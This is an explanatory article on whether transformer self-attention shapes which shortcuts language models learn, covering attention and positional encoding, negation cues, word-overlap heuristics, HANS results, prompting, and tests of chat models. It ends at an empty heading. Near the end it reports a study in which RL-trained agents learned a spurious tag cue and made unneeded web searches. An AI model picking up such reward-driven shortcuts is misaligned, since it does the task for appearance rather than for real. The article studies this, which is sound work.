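# How transformer attention affects which shortcuts language models learn

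## What attention computes, and what counts as a shortcut

A transformer is a neural network that processes text using self-attention, an operation that lets each word draw information from the words around it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models now use it.

Language models often learn shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on data like the training data but fail when an accidental regularity disappears. Suppose a model has to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and in its training examples the word "not" appears mostly in contradictions. The model can score well by responding to "not" alone. It will then fail on a pair such as "The shop is closed" and "The shop is not open", which contains "not" but no contradiction.

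The way self-attention relates words to one another could make some rules easier to learn than others. But the training data, the training objective and pretraining could each produce the same behaviour, so attention may not explain which shortcuts language models learn. Telling these causes apart requires some detail about what attention does.

### From tokens to attention weights

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google model of the same name with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A language model stores a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In the original transformer, each embedding has 512 numbers. Two occurrences of "not" start with the same embedding regardless of the words around them, so the layers above have to supply the context.

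A self-attention layer multiplies each token's current representation by three learned matrices and so obtains three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token *j*. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way.) This gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the new representation of token *i* is the average of all the values under those weights:

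$$h_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share that token *i* gives to token *j*, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices and write the same thing as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

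"Attention Is All You Need" divides attention scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of high-dimensional vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the model's parameters.

If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so a lead of 2 is enough here to give one token most of the weight in the average. No weight is ever exactly zero, since the exponential of any finite number is positive. Each token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. In a text of 20 tokens where one scores 2 and the rest score 0, the leading token's weight is only 0.28, and its score would have to be 5 for its weight to reach 0.89.

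One such average per layer would blur together different kinds of relation, so transformers run several attention operations side by side, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The original model has eight heads per layer. After attention, a feed-forward network processes each token separately, applying the same two linear maps with a simple non-linear function between them. The feed-forward network has considerably more learned parameters than attention does (Joshi, 2025, *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*), but it never mixes tokens. A rule that connects two words, such as "not" and the verb it negates, must therefore use attention at some point. A rule that depends on one word needs attention only to carry information about that word to the position where the model produces its answer.

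### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the causal mask

Most language models learn in stages, starting with pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled text. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words, by picking 15% of the tokens at random, hiding most of them, and making the model predict the originals. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. In fine-tuning, the same network trains further on a labelled dataset for a specific task, and all its weights can change.

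A common classification task is natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. BERT joins the two sentences into one sequence with a special classification token in front. After the last layer, it multiplies that token's vector by a small matrix added for the task, which gives one number, called a logit, per label. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The prediction can therefore use only the information about the sentences that has reached the classification token by the final layer.

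In BERT, every token can draw on every other token, to its left and right. GPT-style models learn by predicting the next token, which would be trivial if a token could draw on the ones after it. They therefore use a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax and so makes their weights exactly zero. Devlin and colleagues describe the smaller version of BERT and the first GPT as nearly identical in architecture apart from this mask. But the two models also differ in pretraining task, so a difference in the shortcuts they learn would not by itself show that the mask was responsible.

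### Attention as a graph of words

The assumptions about language built into attention can be described in terms of graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. A graph neural network updates each node in rounds of message passing. Joshi divides each round into three steps. Every neighbour of a node produces a message, the network combines the messages in a way that ignores their order, and it uses the result to update the node. He shows that a transformer layer fits this scheme exactly if the tokens are the nodes and every token is a neighbour of every other. The message from token *j* to token *i* is *j*'s value times the attention weight, the layer sums these messages, and the feed-forward network performs the update.

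The graph picture matters here because it gives a vocabulary for inductive bias. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, describe an inductive bias as whatever makes a learning algorithm prioritise one solution over another independently of the observed data. A relational inductive bias, in their usage, constrains how the parts of an input relate and interact. They admit that this is not a precise definition. They apply it to four common components of neural networks:

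| Component | Entities | Relations | Relational inductive bias | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | Units | All-to-all | Weak | None |
| Convolutional layer | Grid elements | Local | Locality | Shifts in space |
| Recurrent layer | Time steps | Sequential | Sequentiality | Shifts in time |
| Graph network | Nodes | Edges | Arbitrary | Reordering of nodes and edges |

A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, applies one small filter across a whole picture, so it favours patterns among neighbouring pixels. A recurrent layer reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward, so it favours links between nearby steps. Battaglia and colleagues' table has no row for attention. Later in the paper, they treat it as a kind of graph network in which every word in a sentence connects to every other word and the several heads act like several types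 of edge.

Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, turned this reading into theorems. They define a relational inductive bias as a graph over the elements of an input, and they observe that deleting an edge from the graph amounts to setting a score to minus infinity. Without a mask every score is finite and every attention weight is above zero, so full self-attention assumes a fully connected graph. With a causal mask, token *i* receives from token *j* only if *j* is at or before *i*. That relation holds between any two positions in one direction or the other and chains together consistently, which makes it a total order. BERT has the first kind of attention and GPT the second. (BERT's "masked" tokens are a different thing: they are hidden words, and they remove no edges.)

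A fully connected graph is a weak assumption because it rules out no connections, which is why Battaglia and colleagues call the bias of a fully connected layer weak. Attention assumes more than such a layer, because it applies the same query, key and value matrices to every pair of tokens. A head can therefore use what it learns about "not" and a following verb at the start of a text when the same pattern appears at the end. Mijangos and colleagues say that a layer that may connect any tokens needs a lot of data to learn which connections are meaningful. They offer this as a limitation of transformers but did not test it. Their theorems concern the connections that a layer permits before any training. The fully connected graph contains both the edge from "not" to its verb and the edge from "not" straight to the classification token, and it gives no reason to expect training to prefer the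 first.

### Where word order comes from

Compare two sentences:

- The critic who did not laugh did cry.
- The critic who did laugh did not cry.

The two sentences use the same eight words but describe opposite evenings. They differ in negation scope, the part of a sentence whose meaning a negating word reverses.

Attention without a positional signal cannot distinguish the two sentences. Its scores depend only on what the tokens are, and its sum is the same in any order. The first layer therefore gives "cry", and every other word, the same vector in both sentences. Each later layer starts from identical vectors, so its outputs are identical too. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, proves that without a positional signal, reordering a transformer's input only reorders its output, so no such model can solve a task in which word order matters.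 A BERT-style classifier of this kind would produce the same vector at the classification token for both sentences, and so the same logits and label, whatever its weights. In terms of formal language theory, according to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), these models can recognise a set of strings only if the set contains every reordering of its members. The paper gives position embeddings and masking as two common remedies.

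Position embeddings, or positional encodings more broadly, attach information about position to each token. Vaswani and colleagues added to every embedding a vector of sines and cosines of the token's position, with wavelengths from about 6 tokens to more than 60,000. They also tried learned vectors and got nearly identical results. BERT learns its position vectors and adds another learned vector that marks whether a token belongs to the first or second sentence. Newer models mostly use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) describes as the dominant choice among open-source language models. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The angles partly cancel in the dot product, so position affects it only through the distance between the two tokens.

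The other remedy is the causal mask. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains how the mask supplies order without any positional encoding, provided the model has at least two layers. Suppose a model processes the sequences a, b, c and b, a, c. In the first layer, the last token, c, attends to the same set {a, b, c} both times, so a one-layer model produces the same output at c. But a attends only to itself in the first sequence and to both b and itself in the second, so its first-layer vector differs between the two. When c attends to a in the second layer, that difference carries over, and the output at c now depends on the order of a and b.

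Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested this by training models with and without positional encodings. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. A GPT-style model with 1.3 billion learned weights reached 13.10 without encodings and 13.05 with learned encodings. A BERT-style model reached 4.06 with learned encodings but 147.18 without, so it essentially failed to learn without them. The GPT-style model also used the word order it had recovered, since shuffling the preceding words raised its average loss on the next token from about 4 to about 11.

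The causal mask still contributes positional information when a model also uses RoPE. The softmax denominator has one term for the first token, two for the second, and so on, so the attention weights depend on absolute position even if the scores depend only on distance. Ruscio and colleagues looked for this dependence on absolute position in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They found most of it in the first five positions and little after the first 25 tokens. In the first five positions, they attributed between 49% and 80% of the effect to the mask, assuming that the mask's contribution and the others are additive.

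The common description of attention as blind to order is true only of attention with neither a mask nor a positional encoding, and no working language model is built that way. The description still helps show which rules attention can compute easily. Suppose one entry of the value vector is 1 for "not" and 0 for every other token, and the classification token gives "not" a score of 5 and everything else 0. In a 20-token input, that entry arrives at the classification token as 0.89 if "not" occurs once and as 0 if it does not occur. A single head in one layer can therefore detect "not" without using its position. To get the critic example right, the model has to combine the identity of "not" with its place relative to two verbs and a relative clause, which it cannot do without information about order.

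This argument explains shortcuts by how easily a model can access a cue. But a classifier that only counts words, with no attention, can easily access the same cue. If ease of access fully explained shortcuts, attention would have little to do with them.

### Shortcuts and the four sources of inductive bias

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on the training data and on new examples from the same source, but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data. Most later work follows this definition. It separates shortcuts from rules that fail even on the training data, and from rules that merely fit accidents of the training data and so fail on new examples from the same source. The intended solution works on all three kinds of data.

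Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all predict the label, so testing on similar pictures can't reveal which of them the network uses. When the researchers moved the objects around, accuracy fell to chance because the network had learned location. They concede that which rule counts as "intended" depends on the observer, since nothing in the training pictures singles out shape.

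Why that rule and not another? Geirhos and colleagues name four things that together make up a model's inductive bias:

- The architecture. Convolutions, for example, make it harder for a network to use location.
- The training data. Most datasets contain opportunities for shortcuts, and adding more data of the same kind rarely removes them.
- The loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. The usual choice for classification, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.
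- The optimisation method. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps on small batches of examples, leans towards simple functions, and large steps favour simple patterns that many examples share.

Pretraining involves more than one of these, because it uses different data and a different loss, and it changes the starting point for fine-tuning.

Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote to their stars-and-moons example that a convolutional network, by design, could not have learned the location shortcut. They give no comparable example of architecture ruling out a shortcut for text. In discussing architecture, they mention that transformers use attention layers to understand context by "modelling relationships between words". Elsewhere in the paper, they report that BERT beat chance on a dataset of arguments by detecting the word "not". They ran no experiment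 linking attention to this shortcut, and they did not say that one causes the other.

If attention affects how much a model relies on the word "not", it is unclear whether it increases or decreases that reliance. Detecting "not" doesn't require relating words to each other, so an architecture biased towards relationships might rely on the cue less. But attention also makes it easy to pass information about one conspicuous word to the output, which could make the model rely on it more. One way to test this is to train a model without attention on the same data, with the same loss and optimiser. If that model relies on "not" to the same degree, the explanation lies mostly outside attention.

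### Three rules a model might learn

The answer may well differ from one shortcut to another, because shortcuts in text require different computations. A model can use a single-word cue just by detecting that word. An overlap cue requires it to compare two stretches of text, for instance by checking how many words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. The intended rule in the critic's case requires it to work out what "not" applies to.

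In this example, the premise is "The critic who did not laugh did cry." The single-word rule outputs "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not" and "entailment" otherwise. The overlap rule outputs "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

| Hypothesis | Single-word rule | Overlap rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic did cry. | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
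| The critic did not cry. | Contradiction | Entailment | Contradiction |
| The critic did not laugh. | Contradiction | Entailment | Entailment |
| The critic did laugh. | Entailment | Entailment | Contradiction |

Each shortcut gets two of the four right, and not the same two.

The overlap rule most closely resembles what attention computes. Identical tokens start from identical embeddings, so a head can easily learn queries and keys that produce a high score between a word in the hypothesis and the same word in the premise. BERT is well suited to this because it reads both sentences as one sequence, which lets its self-attention compare words across them. The rule requires information about which sentence a word belongs to, but not about word order. If attention's pairwise design encourages any particular shortcut, it is more likely to be overlap than the presence of "not", which a model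 that only counts words can detect just as well.

A score on an ordinary test set does not show which rule a model has learned. If most of the pairs resemble "did cry" and "did not cry", the single-word rule gets the same score as a correct grasp of negation. Pairs like "did not laugh" and "did laugh" distinguish the two, but datasets collected for other purposes may contain very few of them.

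## Cue words and word overlap in tests of fine-tuned BERT

Researchers test which rule a model has learned by removing part of the input, or by changing it so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The best-known such test for the word "not" is in Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019).

### BERT and the word "not"

Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a set of short arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason for the claim, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that links a reason to a claim. If the reason is that it is raining and the claim is that you should take an umbrella, the warrant could be that it is bad to get wet. The model has to pick the correct warrant over an alternative that would support the opposite claim. One item from the test set reads:

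- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: People can choose not to use Google.
- Correct warrant: Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- Alternative: All other search engines redirect to Google.

Only the correct warrant contains "not", so a model can get this item right without knowing anything about search engines or monopolies.

The dataset has just 1,210 training items. Niven and Kao fine-tuned the large version of BERT 20 times from different random starting points. Five runs failed to train properly, and the median accuracy was 71.2%. The best run reached 77.0%, close to the 79.8% that people averaged without training in the task. This surprised them, because the items seem to need knowledge of the world that the dataset doesn't supply.

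BERT scores the two warrants separately, each time taking the reason, the claim and one warrant as input, so its attention never connects words in one warrant to words in the other. A cue word that raises a warrant's score is useful mainly when only one of the two warrants contains it.

Niven and Kao's measures of a cue follow from this. The applicability $\alpha_k$ of a cue $k$ is the number of items in which it occurs in one warrant but not the other. Its productivity $\pi_k$ is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct. Its coverage $\xi_k=\alpha_k/n$ is the share of all $n$ items to which it applies. Since there are two options, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 0.5. A model that follows the cue where it applies and guesses elsewhere has an expected accuracy of

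$$\pi_k\,\xi_k+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\xi_k)$$

The strongest single-word cue found was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64 over the whole dataset. Using this cue where it applies and guessing at random elsewhere would give an accuracy of 0.61 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36, or about 57%.

| Part of the dataset | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy from "not" plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
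| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 52% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57% |

On the test set, choosing the warrant that contains "not" is hardly better than guessing. But when Niven and Kao trained and tested BERT on the warrants alone, with no claim or reason, its best run reached 71.2% accuracy. Nobody can judge an argument from its warrants alone, so BERT must have used cues, and most of them must have been cues other than the mere presence of "not", which is the common explanation for its performance on this task. Niven and Kao list some candidates, including "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot".

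They explain the remaining six points, from 71% to 77%, by adding back one part of the argument at a time. The best run rose by four points with the reason and by two with the claim. This sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares only the best runs and separate gains need not add up. The median run fell from 67.5% on warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason and 50.3% with the claim.

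Their mirrored dataset is more convincing. Each item's alternative warrant supports the opposite claim, so they could negate the claim and swap the correct answer. For example, the correct warrant for "Google is a harmful monopoly" is "All other search engines redirect to Google". They tested BERT on the original and mirrored items together, so every pair of warrants appeared twice with opposite answers. Any rule that uses only the warrants picks the same one both times, so it scores exactly 50%. BERT's best run scored 53.3% and its median run 50.5%. If BERT had combined cues with some understanding of the arguments, it should have scored well above chance.

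Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems fair for BERT trained on these 1,210 items, but the architecture might still learn more from other data. They mention in a footnote that training on mirrored items brought BERT back above chance, which they attribute to patterns that hold across claims and warrants. If they are right, BERT replaced cues in one text with cues that relate two texts, and it needs attention to use the second kind.

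Niven and Kao also tested two simpler models: a "bag of vectors", which pools word embeddings and ignores word order, and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. On warrants alone, the bag of vectors reached 60.6% in its best run and the BiLSTM 57.7%. Models can therefore use cues in the warrants without attention, although BERT gained more accuracy from them. Niven and Kao also compared the items that each model found easy, and found that BERT relied less on "not" than the other two did. They suggest that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and use different cues.

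This is the only hint in their results that attention might reduce reliance on a single-word cue, and pretraining confounds it. All of BERT's layers were pretrained, while the two simpler models started with only pretrained word embeddings and had to learn everything else from the 1,210 items. An earlier system called GIST, which had first learned from NLI data, averaged 71.1% on the ordinary test set, compared with 71.6% for BERT's successful runs. Earlier training can evidently bring a model without BERT to about the same level, though Niven and Kao did not check whether GIST used the same cues.

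### Negation words in NLI data

In the argument dataset, "not" is a weak cue that applies to most items. Negation words in NLI data are much stronger cues, but they apply to far fewer examples.

For SNLI and MultiNLI, the two large NLI datasets of the period, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that is neutral. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, where always giving the most common label would score 34.3% and 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a BiLSTM on the hypotheses alone for each of ten datasets. It did better than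 always giving the most common label on six of them, and scored 69.0% on SNLI.

Negation accounts for part of this. Poliak and colleagues computed how often each word in an SNLI hypothesis went with each label:

$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\mathrm{count}(w,l)}{\mathrm{count}(w)}$$

"Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "No" occurred 31 times, 84% of them in contradictions. This is probably because negating a premise is an easy way to contradict it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of a worker who contradicts a premise about a boy in a large pool by writing "Nobody is in a pool".

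MultiNLI has the same pattern, and examples that go against it are rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a training set of 206,175 MultiNLI examples. Only 1,521 of them (0.7%) are entailments with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". That list comes from Gururangan and colleagues' analysis of the words that best indicate contradiction, and it does not include "not". Even the most common of the five words most indicative of contradiction in MultiNLI appears in just 7.6% of contradictions, so a classifier that gets more than half the dataset right from hypotheses alone must combine many such cues.

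Attention adds fairly little to word counts when a classifier sees only the hypothesis. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) compares BERT with naive Bayes, a classifier based on word counts, in this setting. Trained on SNLI, BERT scored 72% and naive Bayes 64%. Chance is about 33%, so naive Bayes achieved roughly four-fifths of BERT's advantage over chance. The same classifiers scored even higher, 88% and 82%, on hypotheses that GPT-4 had written, so replacing crowd workers with a language model evidently does not remove the give-away words.

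A model that sees both sentences may not use the cues in the data. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They evaluated three strong NLI models, all older than BERT. One of them, the Decomposable Attention model, scored 92.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 69.4% on the hard part. Reliance on cues would produce such a gap, but some hard examples may be harder for other reasons. Deleting the easy examples from the training data may not solve the problem, because if all contradictions with "no" disappear, "no" becomes a cue for the other two labels.

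### Word overlap and the HANS test

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot use word overlap as a cue, because it doesn't see the premise. However, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. If the three labels are equally common, such a hypothesis is an entailment about 96% of the time. According to *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), workers may have reused the premise's words to save effort when they wrote entailments.

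McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test for this cue called HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. It covers three rules, which they call heuristics:

| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
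| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

A parse tree divides a sentence into nested grammatical phrases, called constituents. Every constituent of the premise is also a subsequence of it, and all the words in every such subsequence appear in the premise.

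McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules because the MultiNLI training data support them. They found 2,158 examples that fit the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. For the constituent heuristic, 1,004 examples fit and 58 contradict. In 133 of the 261 examples that contradict the overlap heuristic, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right by adding a rule about negation and keeping the overlap rule for everything else.

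They generated 30,000 test pairs from templates, half of them entailments and half not. The vocabulary was chosen so that every sentence is plausible, which stops a model from rejecting a hypothesis just because it is odd. The correct answer is either "entailment" or "non-entailment", so chance is 50%. They trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS:

| Model | How it processes the sentences | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
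|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Attention between the sentences, no word order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | Recurrent network, plus attention between the sentences | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | Combines phrases along a parse tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | Self-attention, with pretraining | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The last three columns give accuracy on pairs where the heuristic leads to the wrong answer. Where it leads to the right answer, all four models scored between 93% and 100%. BERT's accuracy on lexical overlap was 16% overall but varied by type of pair. It scored 39% on one type with "and", but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Crowd workers found HANS fairly hard but, unlike the models, did not lean towards either answer, scoring 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments.

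Any mechanism that compares tokens can easily use word overlap as a cue. The simplest case is the Decomposable Attention model (DA), which uses attention to match each word of the hypothesis with words in the premise, compares the matches and adds up the results. If the premise is "The actor paid the doctor", the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" produces the same matches as a hypothesis that repeats the premise, so DA has to give both the same label. BERT can make the same comparisons, but its position embeddings allow it to tell the two hypotheses apart.

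The other models only partly support the idea that comparing tokens leads to the overlap cue. ESIM fits, since it also uses attention to match words across the two sentences. SPINN does not fit, because it got only 2% of the misleading overlap pairs right even though it has no attention and turns each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two. BERT relies on attention more than any of the others and made the fewest errors of this kind. If attention were the main source of the overlap cue, one would expect models that rely on it more to make more of these errors.

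However, BERT's lead is hard to interpret. McCoy and colleagues note that only BERT was pretrained, which could explain its better score. The lead is also small compared with the variation between runs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinary fine-tuned BERT scores 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the misleading overlap pairs in HANS, with a spread of 9.8 points. A typical run could therefore score much like DA or ESIM.

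McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, and retrained all four models. BERT and ESIM then got essentially all of the misleading pairs right, and SPINN got at least 90% of each type right. DA reached only 26% on lexical overlap, because it has no access to word order. DA's failure was therefore partly due to its architecture, but the other three models could represent the correct rule and had not learned it from MultiNLI.

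Part of this improvement could come from memorising the templates. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, BERT did well on some of these, such as those with "probably" and "certainly". But it scored 0% on entailments with passive premises, probably because the added data still included many examples with passive premises and no entailment. On a separate set of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on misleading pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

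McCoy et al. conclude that MultiNLI contributes more to the problem than the models' architectures do. In earlier tests, the same BERT model did well at subject-verb agreement, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. Its failure on swapped subjects and objects is therefore unlikely to come from an inability to represent the difference. They think architecture also plays some role, since SPINN handled constituents better than DA and ESIM after training on the same data.

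BERT also relies on word overlap in other tasks. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned it to answer questions about short passages. They then replaced the wrong options with sentences from the passage whose words they had put in random order, which a person would reject at once. On MCScript, which has two options per question, BERT's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 14.5%, so it chose the scrambled sentence about six times out of seven. BERT trained on passages with scrambled words still scored 86.5% on the ordinary MCScript test, so it hardly needed word order for that dataset.

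Word overlap is easy to miss in a search that isn't designed to look for it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an automatic search for shortcuts in MultiNLI that used a language model to read examples and a statistical method to find telling phrases. The proposed cues were style, complexity and the word "because", but not overlap, since neither method represented the relation between premise and hypothesis.

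### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

All the models so far learned a new output layer for their task. Prompting avoids this by turning the task into the pretraining task of predicting a hidden word. For NLI, the prompt is the premise, a question mark, a hidden word and the hypothesis. If the model predicts "yes", the answer counts as entailment, "maybe" as neutral and "no" as contradiction. A pretrained model can attempt this without any labelled examples, so researchers can check whether it already uses the overlap cue before fine-tuning.

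*Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) tested RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but a different pretraining recipe, before and after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, it scored 51.1% on MultiNLI and 62.6% on HANS. After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, its MultiNLI score rose to 84.3% and its HANS score fell to 54.8%. On overlap pairs, it was right almost every time when the heuristic gave the correct answer and less than 10% of the time when the heuristic gave the wrong one. The number of examples seemed to matter more than the number of training steps. A penalty for moving the weights far from their pretrained values brought the HANS score back up to 60.2% but lowered the MultiNLI score by 1.6 points.

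*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) reports the same change in BERT. Without fine-tuning, a prompted BERT scored 57.5% on HANS entailments and 53.1% on non-entailments. With 32 examples, the scores were already 98.3% and 3.3%, and with 512 they were 100% and 0.1%.

These comparisons are useful because the architecture stays the same throughout. Self-attention alone did not make either model follow the overlap rule, but fine-tuning on a small amount of NLI data did. The balance before fine-tuning is weak evidence, however, because the prompted BERT scored only 42.0% on MultiNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, and a shortcut is hard to detect in a model that barely does the task. Attention could still be the reason so few examples are enough.

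Prompting does not keep a model from relying on shortcuts once it is fine-tuned on the task. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned a prompted RoBERTa on just 16 MultiNLI examples per label. It scored 98.7% on HANS pairs where word overlap gives the right answer and 7.4% on pairs where it gives the wrong one. Scrambling the words made little difference to its answers.

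In another of their experiments, RoBERTa needed more data to learn cues found in a single text. COPA is a dataset in which a model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, and in some of its questions the wording of the options gives away the answer. RoBERTa scored at most two points higher on those questions than on the rest when trained on up to 32 examples, and 4.6 points higher when trained on 100. Overlap cues may therefore be quicker to learn than cue words, as one would expect if attention favoured comparisons between tokens. But the tasks and datasets differ, and Kavumba and colleagues did not set out to compare the two kinds of cue.

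### Tests on larger models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight chat models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, without any fine-tuning on their part. They used 3,000 MultiNLI examples as a standard set and 3,000 pairs from HANS for each heuristic. For negation, they added a true but irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis in the standard set, which leaves the correct label unchanged. With a plain prompt and no examples, some of the results were:

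| Model | Standard set | Lexical overlap fails | Constituent fails | Irrelevant negation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% | 54.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 47.2% | 53.1% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7% | 40.7% | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 0.8% | 54.6% |

GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro largely avoided the errors that the simplest overlap cue almost always caused in BERT. Both are transformers, so scale and training can outweigh whatever attention contributes to reliance on that cue. The constituent heuristic still caused some errors in every model in the table.

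GPT-4 lost 31 points in the negation test, and Yuan and colleagues found that it predicted "contradiction" more often. Some of that loss is probably due to the strangeness of the added phrase rather than the word "not". In another of their tests, they added phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", five times over, and GPT-4 fell to 67.4%. The two tests differ in the number and position of the phrases, so they do not show how much of the 31-point loss is due to strangeness.

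Including examples in the prompt often made results worse. With three examples, LLaMA2-Chat-70B correctly classified 100% of the lexical overlap entailments but only 3.6% of the non-entailments. Asking the models to reason step by step helped in many cases. It raised LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy from 40.7% to 69.7% on misleading overlap pairs and GPT-4's from 80.0% to 94.0% on misleading constituents. On misleading subsequences, however, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

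More recent work suggests that both cues still affect models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to draw inferences from metaphors more accurately when the premise and hypothesis share more words, although shorter sentences are also associated with better results. Models can also make the opposite error of ignoring "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 changed their answers only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time when a prompt was negated.

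*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) shows that agents can still pick up a single-token cue during training. The agents could search the web or run Python code, and they were trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The researchers added an invented tag resembling a web index number to some of the factual questions used for training. When the tag later appeared in school maths problems, unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 points. The reverse experiment, with code-related tags in maths training, produced almost no unnecessary use of Python on one set of factual questions and only a small increase on another. During training, the agents had improved steadily on factual questions and hardly at all on maths. Both experiments used the same kind of attention, which suggests that the difference came from what training rewarded.

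### Why test scores do not settle the cause

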